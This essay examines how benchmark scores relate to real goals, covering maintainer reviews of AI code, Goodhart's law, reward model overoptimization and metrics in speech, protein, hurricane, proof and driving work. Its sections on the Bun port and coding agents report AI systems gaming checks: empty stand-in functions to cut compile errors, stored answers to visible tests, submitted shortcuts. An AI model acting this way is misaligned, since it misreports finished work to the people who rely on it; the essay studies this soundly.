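A perfect score also tells us less when the benchmark has few items. Reading 50 random envelopes correctly would show only that a machine's success rate is probably above about 94%, and a machine at that level would read ten in a row correctly only 55% of the time. Yet just 16% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any uncertainty estimate or statistical test.

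A random sample from one day's mail also can't represent mail that arrives later in a different form, such as Christmas cards with decorative handwriting. The post office can check this by repeating the test with new envelopes in December. The machine has learned to read postcodes in general if its score holds up, and if the score falls, the errors will show what was missing. New questions can test language models in the same way, and they also reveal memorised answers. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on newly written problems than on similar ones in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

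The insurer could test its program in the same way by drawing 1,000 claims at random from those that arrive next month. About 200 would be difficult. At an hour each, assessors would need about 200 hours to decide them, or 400 if two people decided each claim independently. The assessors would still disagree about some claims, and for those a fair test would accept any decision that a competent assessor could defend. The program could then get a perfect score without copying one person's judgement. This test takes far more work than comparing payouts from the archive, but a perfect score would mean that the program can do the job.

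## Does passing an automatic test mean that the work is done?

A fair test of the insurer's program needs competent assessors to judge its decisions. Software projects already have such assessors, called *maintainers*, who look after the project. A developer submits a proposed change as a *pull request*, and a maintainer decides whether to *merge* it into the official code. A maintainer may reject a change that passes every test if it solves only part of the problem, breaks something the tests don't cover, or would be hard to look after later.

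SWE-bench Verified replaces that decision with automatic tests. OpenAI's audit showed that these tests sometimes reject correct work, but maintainers can show how often the tests accept work that isn't good enough.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published its largest comparison of this kind. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* names the researchers as Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu, Joel Becker and Nate Rush. They recruited four maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. They worked on GitHub, as they ordinarily do, without being told whether a person or a model had written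 each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. So acceptance depends partly on who is reviewing and on the standards at the time. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. They counted any change that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

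The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The baseline includes only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. Across that range, the adjusted gap would be about 16 to 30 points, so the main result doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

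The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were too long or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. In a meaningful share of cases, the change passed the tests but didn't properly fix the reported problem. A user might accept clumsy code, but a benchmark score is supposed to count fixed problems, so these changes should not have counted.

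Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes that passed the tests also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more core failures among the changes that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them, but maintainers rejected them for poor code quality, so the share that passed both the tests and the maintainers' review barely rose. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved the quality of the code, which the automatic score doesn't measure.

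The acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR calls this weak evidence, since the standard error was 5.5 points. When the researchers kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn alone the acceptance rate rose faster than the score. The study is strong evidence that the score overstated how much of the work was ready to merge, but it can't show whether the gap was growing.

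METR also estimated how long a task could be, in human working time, before a model's success rate fell to 50%. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this length was about 50 minutes by the automatic tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark has few long tasks.

METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what models can do. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the complaints about quality. The reviewers also lacked their usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the old human-written changes, but their instructions to overlook missing tests helped the models. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Becker said that when capabilities double every three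 to six months, even a tenfold gap closes fast. At that rate, closing it would take 10 to 20 months.

When reviewers know that an AI wrote a change, prejudice may also affect their decisions. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed automatic checks. For changes that only reorganise code, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-written version than the human one, and 21 were more willing. METR's maintainers were not told who wrote each change, which should have reduced this effect, although they could still guess.

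A maintainer's approval is also a proxy for working software. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied AI agents' attempts to make slow programs faster. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' fixes, compared with 80% of human ones. When the researchers measured 30 of the merged agent fixes, 18 delivered the expected gain, and 9 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests supplied with the fix also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show that the fix worked.

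### From writing code to software in use

Customers benefit from software only after somebody has reviewed it, released it and persuaded people to use it. Early field experiments measured work well before that point. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers. Those with access to a tool that suggested code as they typed completed about 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

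Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would not include people privately using AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

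| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a chain of production in which each stage combines the output of the last stage with human work, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to ship. Their estimate of how easily one can replace the other, called the *elasticity of substitution*, is 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, a simplification made here for illustration, one stage of the chain produces

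output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of code from the earlier stage and *H* is the human work, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it further than 26% unless people also do more. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

The last step, from release to use, showed no gain. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps had risen in most of the four marketplaces studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data don't show which explanation is right, and they don't cover software that companies write for their own use.

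In June 2025, one company's technology chief made merged pull requests an official target, telling engineers to double the number per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there. Monthly merged pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Developers' own use of AI accounted for a rise of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase affected everyone at the same time, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from AI.

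He et al. found no sign that developers met the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose when each developer started using AI, rather than when the company announced the target. The share of *reverts*, changes that undo an earlier one, did not increase.

Those are good reasons to think that the developers really produced more code, but weaker evidence about its quality, because the company's review process changed during the same period. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the averages above, the number of changes per developer each month that received such a comment rose only from about eight to nine, while the number that didn't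 grew from 13 to 35. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, which may take longer when fewer people are looking. The researchers found no sudden drop in quality but couldn't rule out a slower one.

The two studies are consistent. Demirer and colleagues also found that pull requests more than doubled, and that the gains shrank mainly at later stages, which He and colleagues didn't measure.

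### The port of Bun to Rust

In one very large job, passing the tests came close to finishing the work. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how about 64 copies of Claude worked at once for 11 days, translating 535,496 lines, until the new version passed the whole test suite on all six platforms. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

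The test suite missed 19 known regressions, things that worked in the old version but not in the new one. One came from an instruction inside an internal check. Zig always ran the instruction, but Rust strips such checks from the version that users receive, removing the instruction too. The team fixed all 19, and the rewrite also removed 128 bugs from the previous version. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switched to the Rust version in June. Willison (2026) confirmed this as far as an outsider could, by finding an unreleased Bun version number in an installed copy of the tool. According to Sumner, the tool started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed".

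The tests matched the goal unusually well here because the goal was a program that behaved like the old one. Bun's developers had more than 60,000 tests, which made over a million separate checks and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The old code also defined what the new code should do in every case. A request for a new feature usually comes with neither a test suite like this nor existing code to match.

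Sumner didn't rely on the score alone, either. For every piece of translated code, two other copies of Claude only looked for faults, and Sumner personally checked that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped them. At one point Claude's instructions were to get every part of the program to *compile*, or turn into a form the computer can run. Claude began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. The number of errors fell, but the program was no nearer to working. Sumner rewrote the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

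### Goodhart's law

The empty stand-ins are an example of *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to Goodhart's observation in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it "for control purposes". In its popular form, the law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways in which this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises:

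- *Regressional*: the proxy is an imperfect match for the goal, so choosing the highest scores partly selects for the mismatch. A basketball team that recruits on height alone will get tall players but miss better ones who are slightly shorter.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Longer answers to a question are often more informative, but a ten-page answer is rarely better than a one-page answer.
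- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. Careful people study hard for the driving theory test and also drive safely. A course that drills the answers raises marks without making anyone more careful.
- *Adversarial*: someone deliberately exploits the proxy, such as a candidate who buys a stolen answer sheet.

The regressional kind is the mildest. Suppose that the proxy equals the goal plus independent noise, that both follow a bell curve, and that each averages zero. The expected value of the goal for a proxy score *x* is then

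*x* × Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the noise varies as much as the goal does, a proxy score of 2 predicts a goal value of 1, and a score of 4 predicts 2. Half of every apparent gain is an illusion, but pushing the score up still helps.

Whether passing an automatic test means that the work is done depends on how rare the test's large errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome of maximizing a measure depends on how likely extreme differences between the measure and the goal are. For example, if a marking program scores 1,000 essays out of 100 but adds 500 points to one of them by mistake, that essay will come top, and its quality will be average. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and *strong*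 when it does harm.

### The proxy reward and the gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the harm develops. Developers of chatbots often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, as a proxy for people's judgement, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Checking the chatbot against real people at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model instead and called its score the *gold* reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, whose scores were the *proxy* rewards.

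They then raised the proxy reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n*, has a language model write *n* answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger *n* puts more pressure on the proxy. To measure how far either method had moved the answers away from the original model's usual ones, the researchers used a standard quantity called KL divergence, which for best-of-n is

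KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With *d* as the square root of this quantity, they fitted two curves to the average gold reward:

best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Both curves start at zero for the original model. α describes the early gain, and β describes the damage that later outweighs it. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the other peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy reward kept rising well past these points.

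As an example with invented values, the gold reward under best-of-n could have α = 1 and β = 0.25. The proxy reward bends much less, so it could follow a similar curve with α = 1.2 and β = 0.05.

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | *d* | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.03 | 0.81 |

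The gold reward peaks at *d* = 2, or about 147 answers. At 1,000 answers, the proxy is rising by 0.96 per unit of *d* and the gold reward is falling by 0.22. A developer who could see only the proxy column would keep increasing *d* and make the answers worse.

The same thing happened with a riddle from the real experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a pothole, and the gold reward rose to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

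Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. They attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the extremal variant. Under heavy optimization, the chosen answers no longer resemble the ones used to train the reward model on people's preferences, so its scores become unreliable. The regressional variant alone can't explain the fall, because under the noise formula the gold reward would have kept rising.

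The experiment used old models from the GPT-3 family, and its gold reward was another network rather than human opinion, but the general pattern has appeared elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted those results, with GPT-4 as the judge. The effect of the amount of preference data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied it but found no explicit law.

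Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of the adversarial variant. Their own models were not capable of it, but coding agents have since become so.

### Agents that pass tests without solving the task

Coding agents can often run tests while they work, and developers reward models for passing tests during training. Both give an agent an incentive to pass the tests by any means available. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets the reward without doing the intended work.

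*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measured cheating by altering coding tasks so that models could pass only by cheating. Leading models frequently passed, and stronger models generally did so more often. *EvilGenie* (2025) used 145 problems with clear instructions and 9 with ambiguous ones. Reward hacking was far more common on the ambiguous problems, although nine is a small sample. Reward hacking showed no significant trend over time, but *EvilGenie* could not rule out that newer models had stopped cheating only on problems they could now solve and still cheated on harder ones.

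*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 larger programming tasks, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. For each task, the agent could see one set of tests and improve its program until they passed. A second, hidden set tested the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, and a hidden test might need both in one request. The instructions told the agent that users would combine the features, so a program that met the instructions would pass both sets.

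Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap between visible and hidden scores tended to be larger for bigger programs, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The gap's 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. In one extreme case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the answers to the visible tests.

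Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones doesn't prove that a model gamed anything. A programmer who builds two features carefully may still make an honest mistake in how the two work together. The difference hardly matters to a customer, since the program fails either way, but it matters to a developer deciding whether to teach the model better design or stop it from cheating.

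Stronger models cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* but had smaller gaps in *SpecBench*. A difference between the tasks can explain these seemingly conflicting results. The *ImpossibleBench* tasks have no honest solution, so greater skill can only help a model find a dishonest one. A stronger model is more likely to solve the *SpecBench* tasks honestly, so it has less need to cheat. A falling rate of cheating on solvable tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model would behave well on a task beyond its abilities.

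### Remedies and their measured effects

Giving an agent more time doesn't eliminate the inflated scores that hidden tests expose. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap between visible and hidden test scores persisted as agents kept revising their programs, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. More revision gives an agent more chances to improve the design, but also to patch the particular features that the visible tests check.

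Gao and colleagues found that improving the reward model helped. Larger reward models reduced β smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. A common safeguard, penalizing the model for moving too far from the original, had the same effect as stopping the training early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold reward was no better than without the penalty.

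Another option is to keep collecting new human judgements and retrain the reward model during training. Gao and colleagues calculated what this might achieve if α and β stay constant and the distances add up. Dividing the total distance *d* into *k* equal stages, with a new reward model for each, gives

*k* × (*d*/*k*) × (α − β ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(α − β ln *d*) + β*d* ln *k*

The last term is the gain. Going from one stage to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the rounds of fresh judgements. This is a prediction from the fitted curve, not a measured result, and the formula must break down when the stages become very short.

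Human grading catches faults that nobody wrote a test for, and in METR's study it lowered the models' average score by 24 points. But reviewers are scarce, as the company with the doubling target found, and they can miss faults that only a measurement reveals. *Merged, Not Measured* suggests attaching to each performance fix a measurement that maintainers can rerun. This would give them direct evidence of the gain, though the study did not test whether it would improve their decisions.

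The clearest measured success has come from combining several independent checks. For *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 20 programming jobs that would each take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Before accepting a job, they had an AI agent search for ways to cheat on it, and they closed the loopholes it found. They also restricted what agents could access during the work and inspected the results afterwards. For some jobs, such as building a chat program, one stage tests the program's functions, and another agent tries out the finished product as a user would. The score is the lower of the two results, so passing more function tests can't make up for an unusable interface.

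Agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of 1,300 attempts and submitted work containing one in 10.2%. The rate varied widely by model, with GPT-5.5 submitting a shortcut in 26% of 200 attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The checks caught all 132 submitted shortcuts that the researchers identified, and none earned a reward. If the checks had missed them all, false successes would have added about ten points to the average score, on a benchmark where the best system solved less than 30% of the attempts without shortcuts.

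Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower limits because an agent can fit its work to the visible tests without leaving a trace. A single attempt at the benchmark can cost hundreds of dollars and a full set tens of thousands, so a developer could run it on an important new model but not on every version produced during training.

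## In which past cases did the top of the metric match the goal?

Automatic tests have only partly replaced a maintainer's judgement. In five other fields, some systems now score close to the best value of the usual metric, so we can check what their users still lacked at those scores.

### Speech recognition

The usual metric is the *word error rate*. A scoring program lines up the machine's transcript with a human one, the reference, and counts the wrong words (*S*), the missing words (*D*) and the extra words (*I*). If the reference has *N* words,

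word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

The best value is zero, which means the two transcripts match word for word. Every word counts the same. If a caller says "Um, I can't come on Monday" and the machine leaves out "um", it gets one word in six wrong. It gets the same score if it instead writes "can" for "can't", which reverses the message.

Speech recognition researchers moved to progressively harder tasks, from small vocabularies to newspaper articles read aloud, then news broadcasts and finally telephone conversations. The best-known telephone recordings are Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which people call friends and relatives. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) that their system slightly outperformed professional transcribers on both.

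| Recordings | Transcribers' error rate | Microsoft's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| CallHome | 11.3% | 11.0% |

The human error rates depend on how carefully the transcribers worked. Researchers had long cited 4%, but Xiong and colleagues could trace that number only to a "personal communication". To get a better one, they added the test recordings to a week's ordinary work at a commercial transcription company, where one person transcribed the speech and another corrected it. Earlier work on similar calls found error rates between transcribers of 4.1 to 4.5% when they worked extremely carefully and 9.6% when they worked quickly. The machine therefore matched people working at a normal commercial pace, who were probably not at their most accurate.

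IBM researchers then organised their own human transcription. They concluded in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) that parity on Switchboard was attainable but had not yet been achieved, and that on CallHome it was "a distant dream". They noted that nearly all the training recordings resembled Switchboard. A low error rate there therefore partly reflected training on similar calls.

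The test also didn't measure how well a program handles meetings, where people interrupt one another and the program has to work out who said what. Microsoft's system and the transcribers both heard short segments from one side of the call at a time. If Ann says "shall we start" while Ben says "is Carl coming", the correct transcript has no single word order, so the formula above needs extra rules. *Omnilingual-MsASR* (2026), a benchmark for long recordings with several speakers, cites software written to calculate error rates for meetings.

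An average error rate can also hide poor accuracy for some speakers. If 95% of the words in a test come from familiar accents in quiet rooms, with an error rate of 5%, and the rest come from unfamiliar accents or noisy streets, with an error rate of 30%, the overall rate is 6.25%, which looks excellent.

Short, clear English recordings have since become too easy to separate the best systems. *Position* (2026) gives this as one reason for the leaderboard described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which compares 86 systems and includes long recordings and other languages. *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026) reports a 7.4% error rate on short English recordings for a German team's contest entry. On the long ones, the team's two submissions had error rates of 26.9% and 6.4%. The 6.4% result shows that good transcription of long recordings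 is possible, but a buyer couldn't safely infer it from a system's score on short ones.

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which affects what the protein does. Every two years, research groups predict protein shapes for a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers choose proteins whose shapes experimenters have not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers.

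The main score for single chains compares the predicted position of each amino acid with the position that experimenters found:

score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

Here *P*₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their experimental positions after a program has aligned the predicted and experimental structures as closely as possible. *P*₂, *P*₄ and *P*₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. The maximum score is 100, but experiments have errors too, and the organisers informally treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

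According to the announcement of the 2024 contest, which the forum user boboviz (2024) reposted, predictors first got the overall folds of most proteins right in 2018. In 2020, many predictions were about as accurate as experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved that result, with a median score of 92.4.

The success held up on new proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (Yuan, 2025) reports that predictors in the 2024 contest missed no folds. By then, ordinary single chains were so easy to predict that many of the test proteins came from larger assemblies, in which neighbouring chains can change one another's shape. Predictors still had trouble with those changes and with irregular stretches of the chain.

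Proteins often work in complexes, so many biologists want to know more than the shape of one chain. The same announcement describes an enormous improvement in predicting complexes in 2022, but *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* still calls them an unsolved problem. More than 30% of the targets were very difficult, especially antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, and each group got only about a quarter of the difficult targets right.

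Motion is harder to score, because the formula compares a prediction with one fixed structure. If a protein switches between two shapes, a prediction could get a perfect score for matching one and miss the other entirely. The 2024 contest did include some tests of motion. The Prediction Center's *16th Community Wide Experiment* lists two targets for which groups had to predict the range of shapes of a disordered protein, which has no stable fold.

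Drug designers need to know how strongly a candidate drug will bind to a protein. The organisers tested predictions of this in two stages and gave predictors the experimental structures for the second. Gilson, Eberhardt and Škrinjar report that these structures did not improve the predictions. So even a perfect structure score would not have helped those methods, because their main weakness was estimating binding strength from a structure they already had.

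These results are two years old, and current methods are probably better. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych (2025) expected further gains from combining deep learning with physics and from more data on drug-like molecules. Still, the 2020 score was a very good guide to whether AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape of a single chain, but a poor guide to whether the program could design a drug, which the contest's main score had never measured.

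### Hurricane tracks

Forecasters measure *track error* as the distance between the predicted and actual position of a storm's centre. They average it separately for forecasts one day ahead, two days ahead and so on. With an error of zero, they would know exactly where the centre was going, which is one of the main things people on the coast need to know. The atmosphere is too sensitive to small disturbances for anyone to reach zero several days ahead, but every mile of improvement brings the predicted position closer to the actual one.

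Hurricane forecast errors fell for decades before AI models arrived. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model tested on storms from 2023 and 2024. Its three-day forecasts of a storm's position, strength and wind extent were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company compares this gain to a decade of earlier progress.

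The model has also done well in real time. In 2025 the National Hurricane Center found it slightly better than the official forecasts at short range. By September 6, 2026, its five-day track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). But a season has few storms, and errors in successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be correlated, so chance can change a single year's average a lot.

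A low track error doesn't mean that a model predicts a storm's strength well. Local 10 reports that a European AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting tracks in 2025, but its predictions of strength were worse than a simple guess from past averages. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* explains that the model smooths out the strongest winds because its grid is too coarse to show the core of a storm, and that its training method makes the problem worse. DeepMind's model uses a grid of similar size but also learned from records of nearly 5,000 past storms. Even so, its strength forecasts in 2026 were only as good as the official ones, and an older method that corrects and combines several models did better than both.

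People planning an evacuation also need a forecast that doesn't keep changing. DeepMind's model had the lowest average track error for Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, but its predicted path swung back and forth between runs. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. Local 10 explains that the center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to keep the forecast consistent. This worsens their score but makes the forecast more useful for planning an evacuation.

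The rare storms that matter most have the least effect on a model's average error. A model that is off by 60 miles in 19 forecasts and by 460 in the twentieth would have an average error of 80 miles, which beats a model that is always off by 90. But if the twentieth forecast is for a hurricane heading towards a city, the second model would be better.

Hurricane Melissa was a storm of that kind, strengthening very quickly in 2025 and hitting Jamaica in the highest category. According to NOAA, the center's parent agency, the official forecast of its path four days ahead was off by only 11 nautical miles. The center's director told WeatherNation that the center's forecasts of Melissa's strength beat every model at nearly every lead time. Google DeepMind says its model helped the center predict the rapid strengthening. Both claims can be true, since the human forecasters had the model's output.

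DeepMind now produces 1,000 possible futures for each storm instead of 50, which helps with rare outcomes. If a storm has a 0.5% chance of strengthening rapidly, the chance that at least one possible future includes it is 22% with 50 futures and 99% with 1,000. The error of the average track doesn't measure that benefit, so forecasters need a separate score for probabilities.

### Formal proof

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose *kernel*, a small checking program, verifies every step. The metric has two values, accepted and rejected. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem as written follows from the axioms. The proof covers every case the theorem mentions, even if there are infinitely many, so the metric doesn't rely on a sample of test cases.

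Progress on a collection of problems looks like progress on other benchmarks. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) notes that systems now routinely solve over 99% of MiniF2F, a set of high-school-level problems. But the score for a single theorem stays at "rejected" until the proof is finished.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number above 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap two months into the checking, and Wiles published a corrected proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of copies of Claude spent 11 days in August 2026 writing a version that Lean could check. That version is 13 million lines long.

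The agents in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* tracked their progress by counting proved theorems. They had about 2,100 on the second day, more than 10,000 on the sixth and 29,511 at the end. The count was a weak guide to the time left, because the remaining theorems could be easy or very hard. On the fifth morning, the agents planned one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but they finished it that evening.

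What a checker can't establish is whether the formal statement says what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with a basic theorem, that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) Three formal versions look plausible:

- If the set isn't empty, it has a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every point *y* in the set. This is the intended theorem.
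- The same statement without the condition that the set isn't empty. This is false, because an empty set has no points at all.
- For every point *y* there is a point *x* such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). This is true but worthless, since *x* can be *y* itself.

A correctly working kernel will never accept a proof of the second version, but it will accept a one-line proof of the third. Someone who reads only the theorem's name might then think the machine had proved the intended theorem. In a small trial, *The Faithfulness Gap* found that 19% of a leading system's translations of graduate-level mathematics into formal language changed the meaning.

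Other AI systems don't reliably catch such errors. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three faulty statements that passed several rounds of AI checking. The agent kept reorganising its attempted proofs until a person found counterexamples. *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 7,559 formal statements, has corrected 291 that did not mean what they should. Sometimes the original text was at fault. Attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems showed that the question needed several extra conditions.

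There is very little risk that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem means something other than the theorem. People wrote the statement, which fits on one line and needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. A program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics. The thousands of intermediate statements don't need the same scrutiny. If one doesn't mean what the agents intended, it may be useless to them, but Lean's kernel still checks that the final theorem follows from what they actually proved.

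It also helps if someone else writes the formal statement before the proof exists, because the prover then can't adjust it to make the proof easier. *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of such statements, reports that its existing statements were used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It also reports that OpenAI used one for its proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can break down in finite time.

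The checking software can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that would have let a malicious program pass off a false theorem as proved. Using several independent checkers, as Anthropic did, reduces that risk.

Once the statement is settled, an accepted proof fully achieves the goal of knowing that the theorem is true. Mathematicians usually also want to understand why it is true. Anthropic says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation people can follow, and that most of this proof is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

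### Driving

Developers of driverless cars first test them with a person at the wheel. One common metric is the average number of miles between *interventions*, the moments when that person takes over. The best possible result is that the person never has to take over.

A company can reduce how often its drivers intervene without improving the car, by testing on quiet roads or telling drivers to wait longer before they take the wheel. Many interventions are also unnecessary, since a cautious driver will act before it is clear whether the car would have coped. Once the company removes the driver, nobody is left to intervene, so the metric can't be used to judge the finished service.

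Crash rates are much closer to the goal. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its number of crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault. The best value is zero, but even a perfect driver could not guarantee it, because other people can run into a stationary car.

An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles without a human driver found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's data covered more than 270 million miles. The approximate counts in the table come from the percentage reductions and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes.

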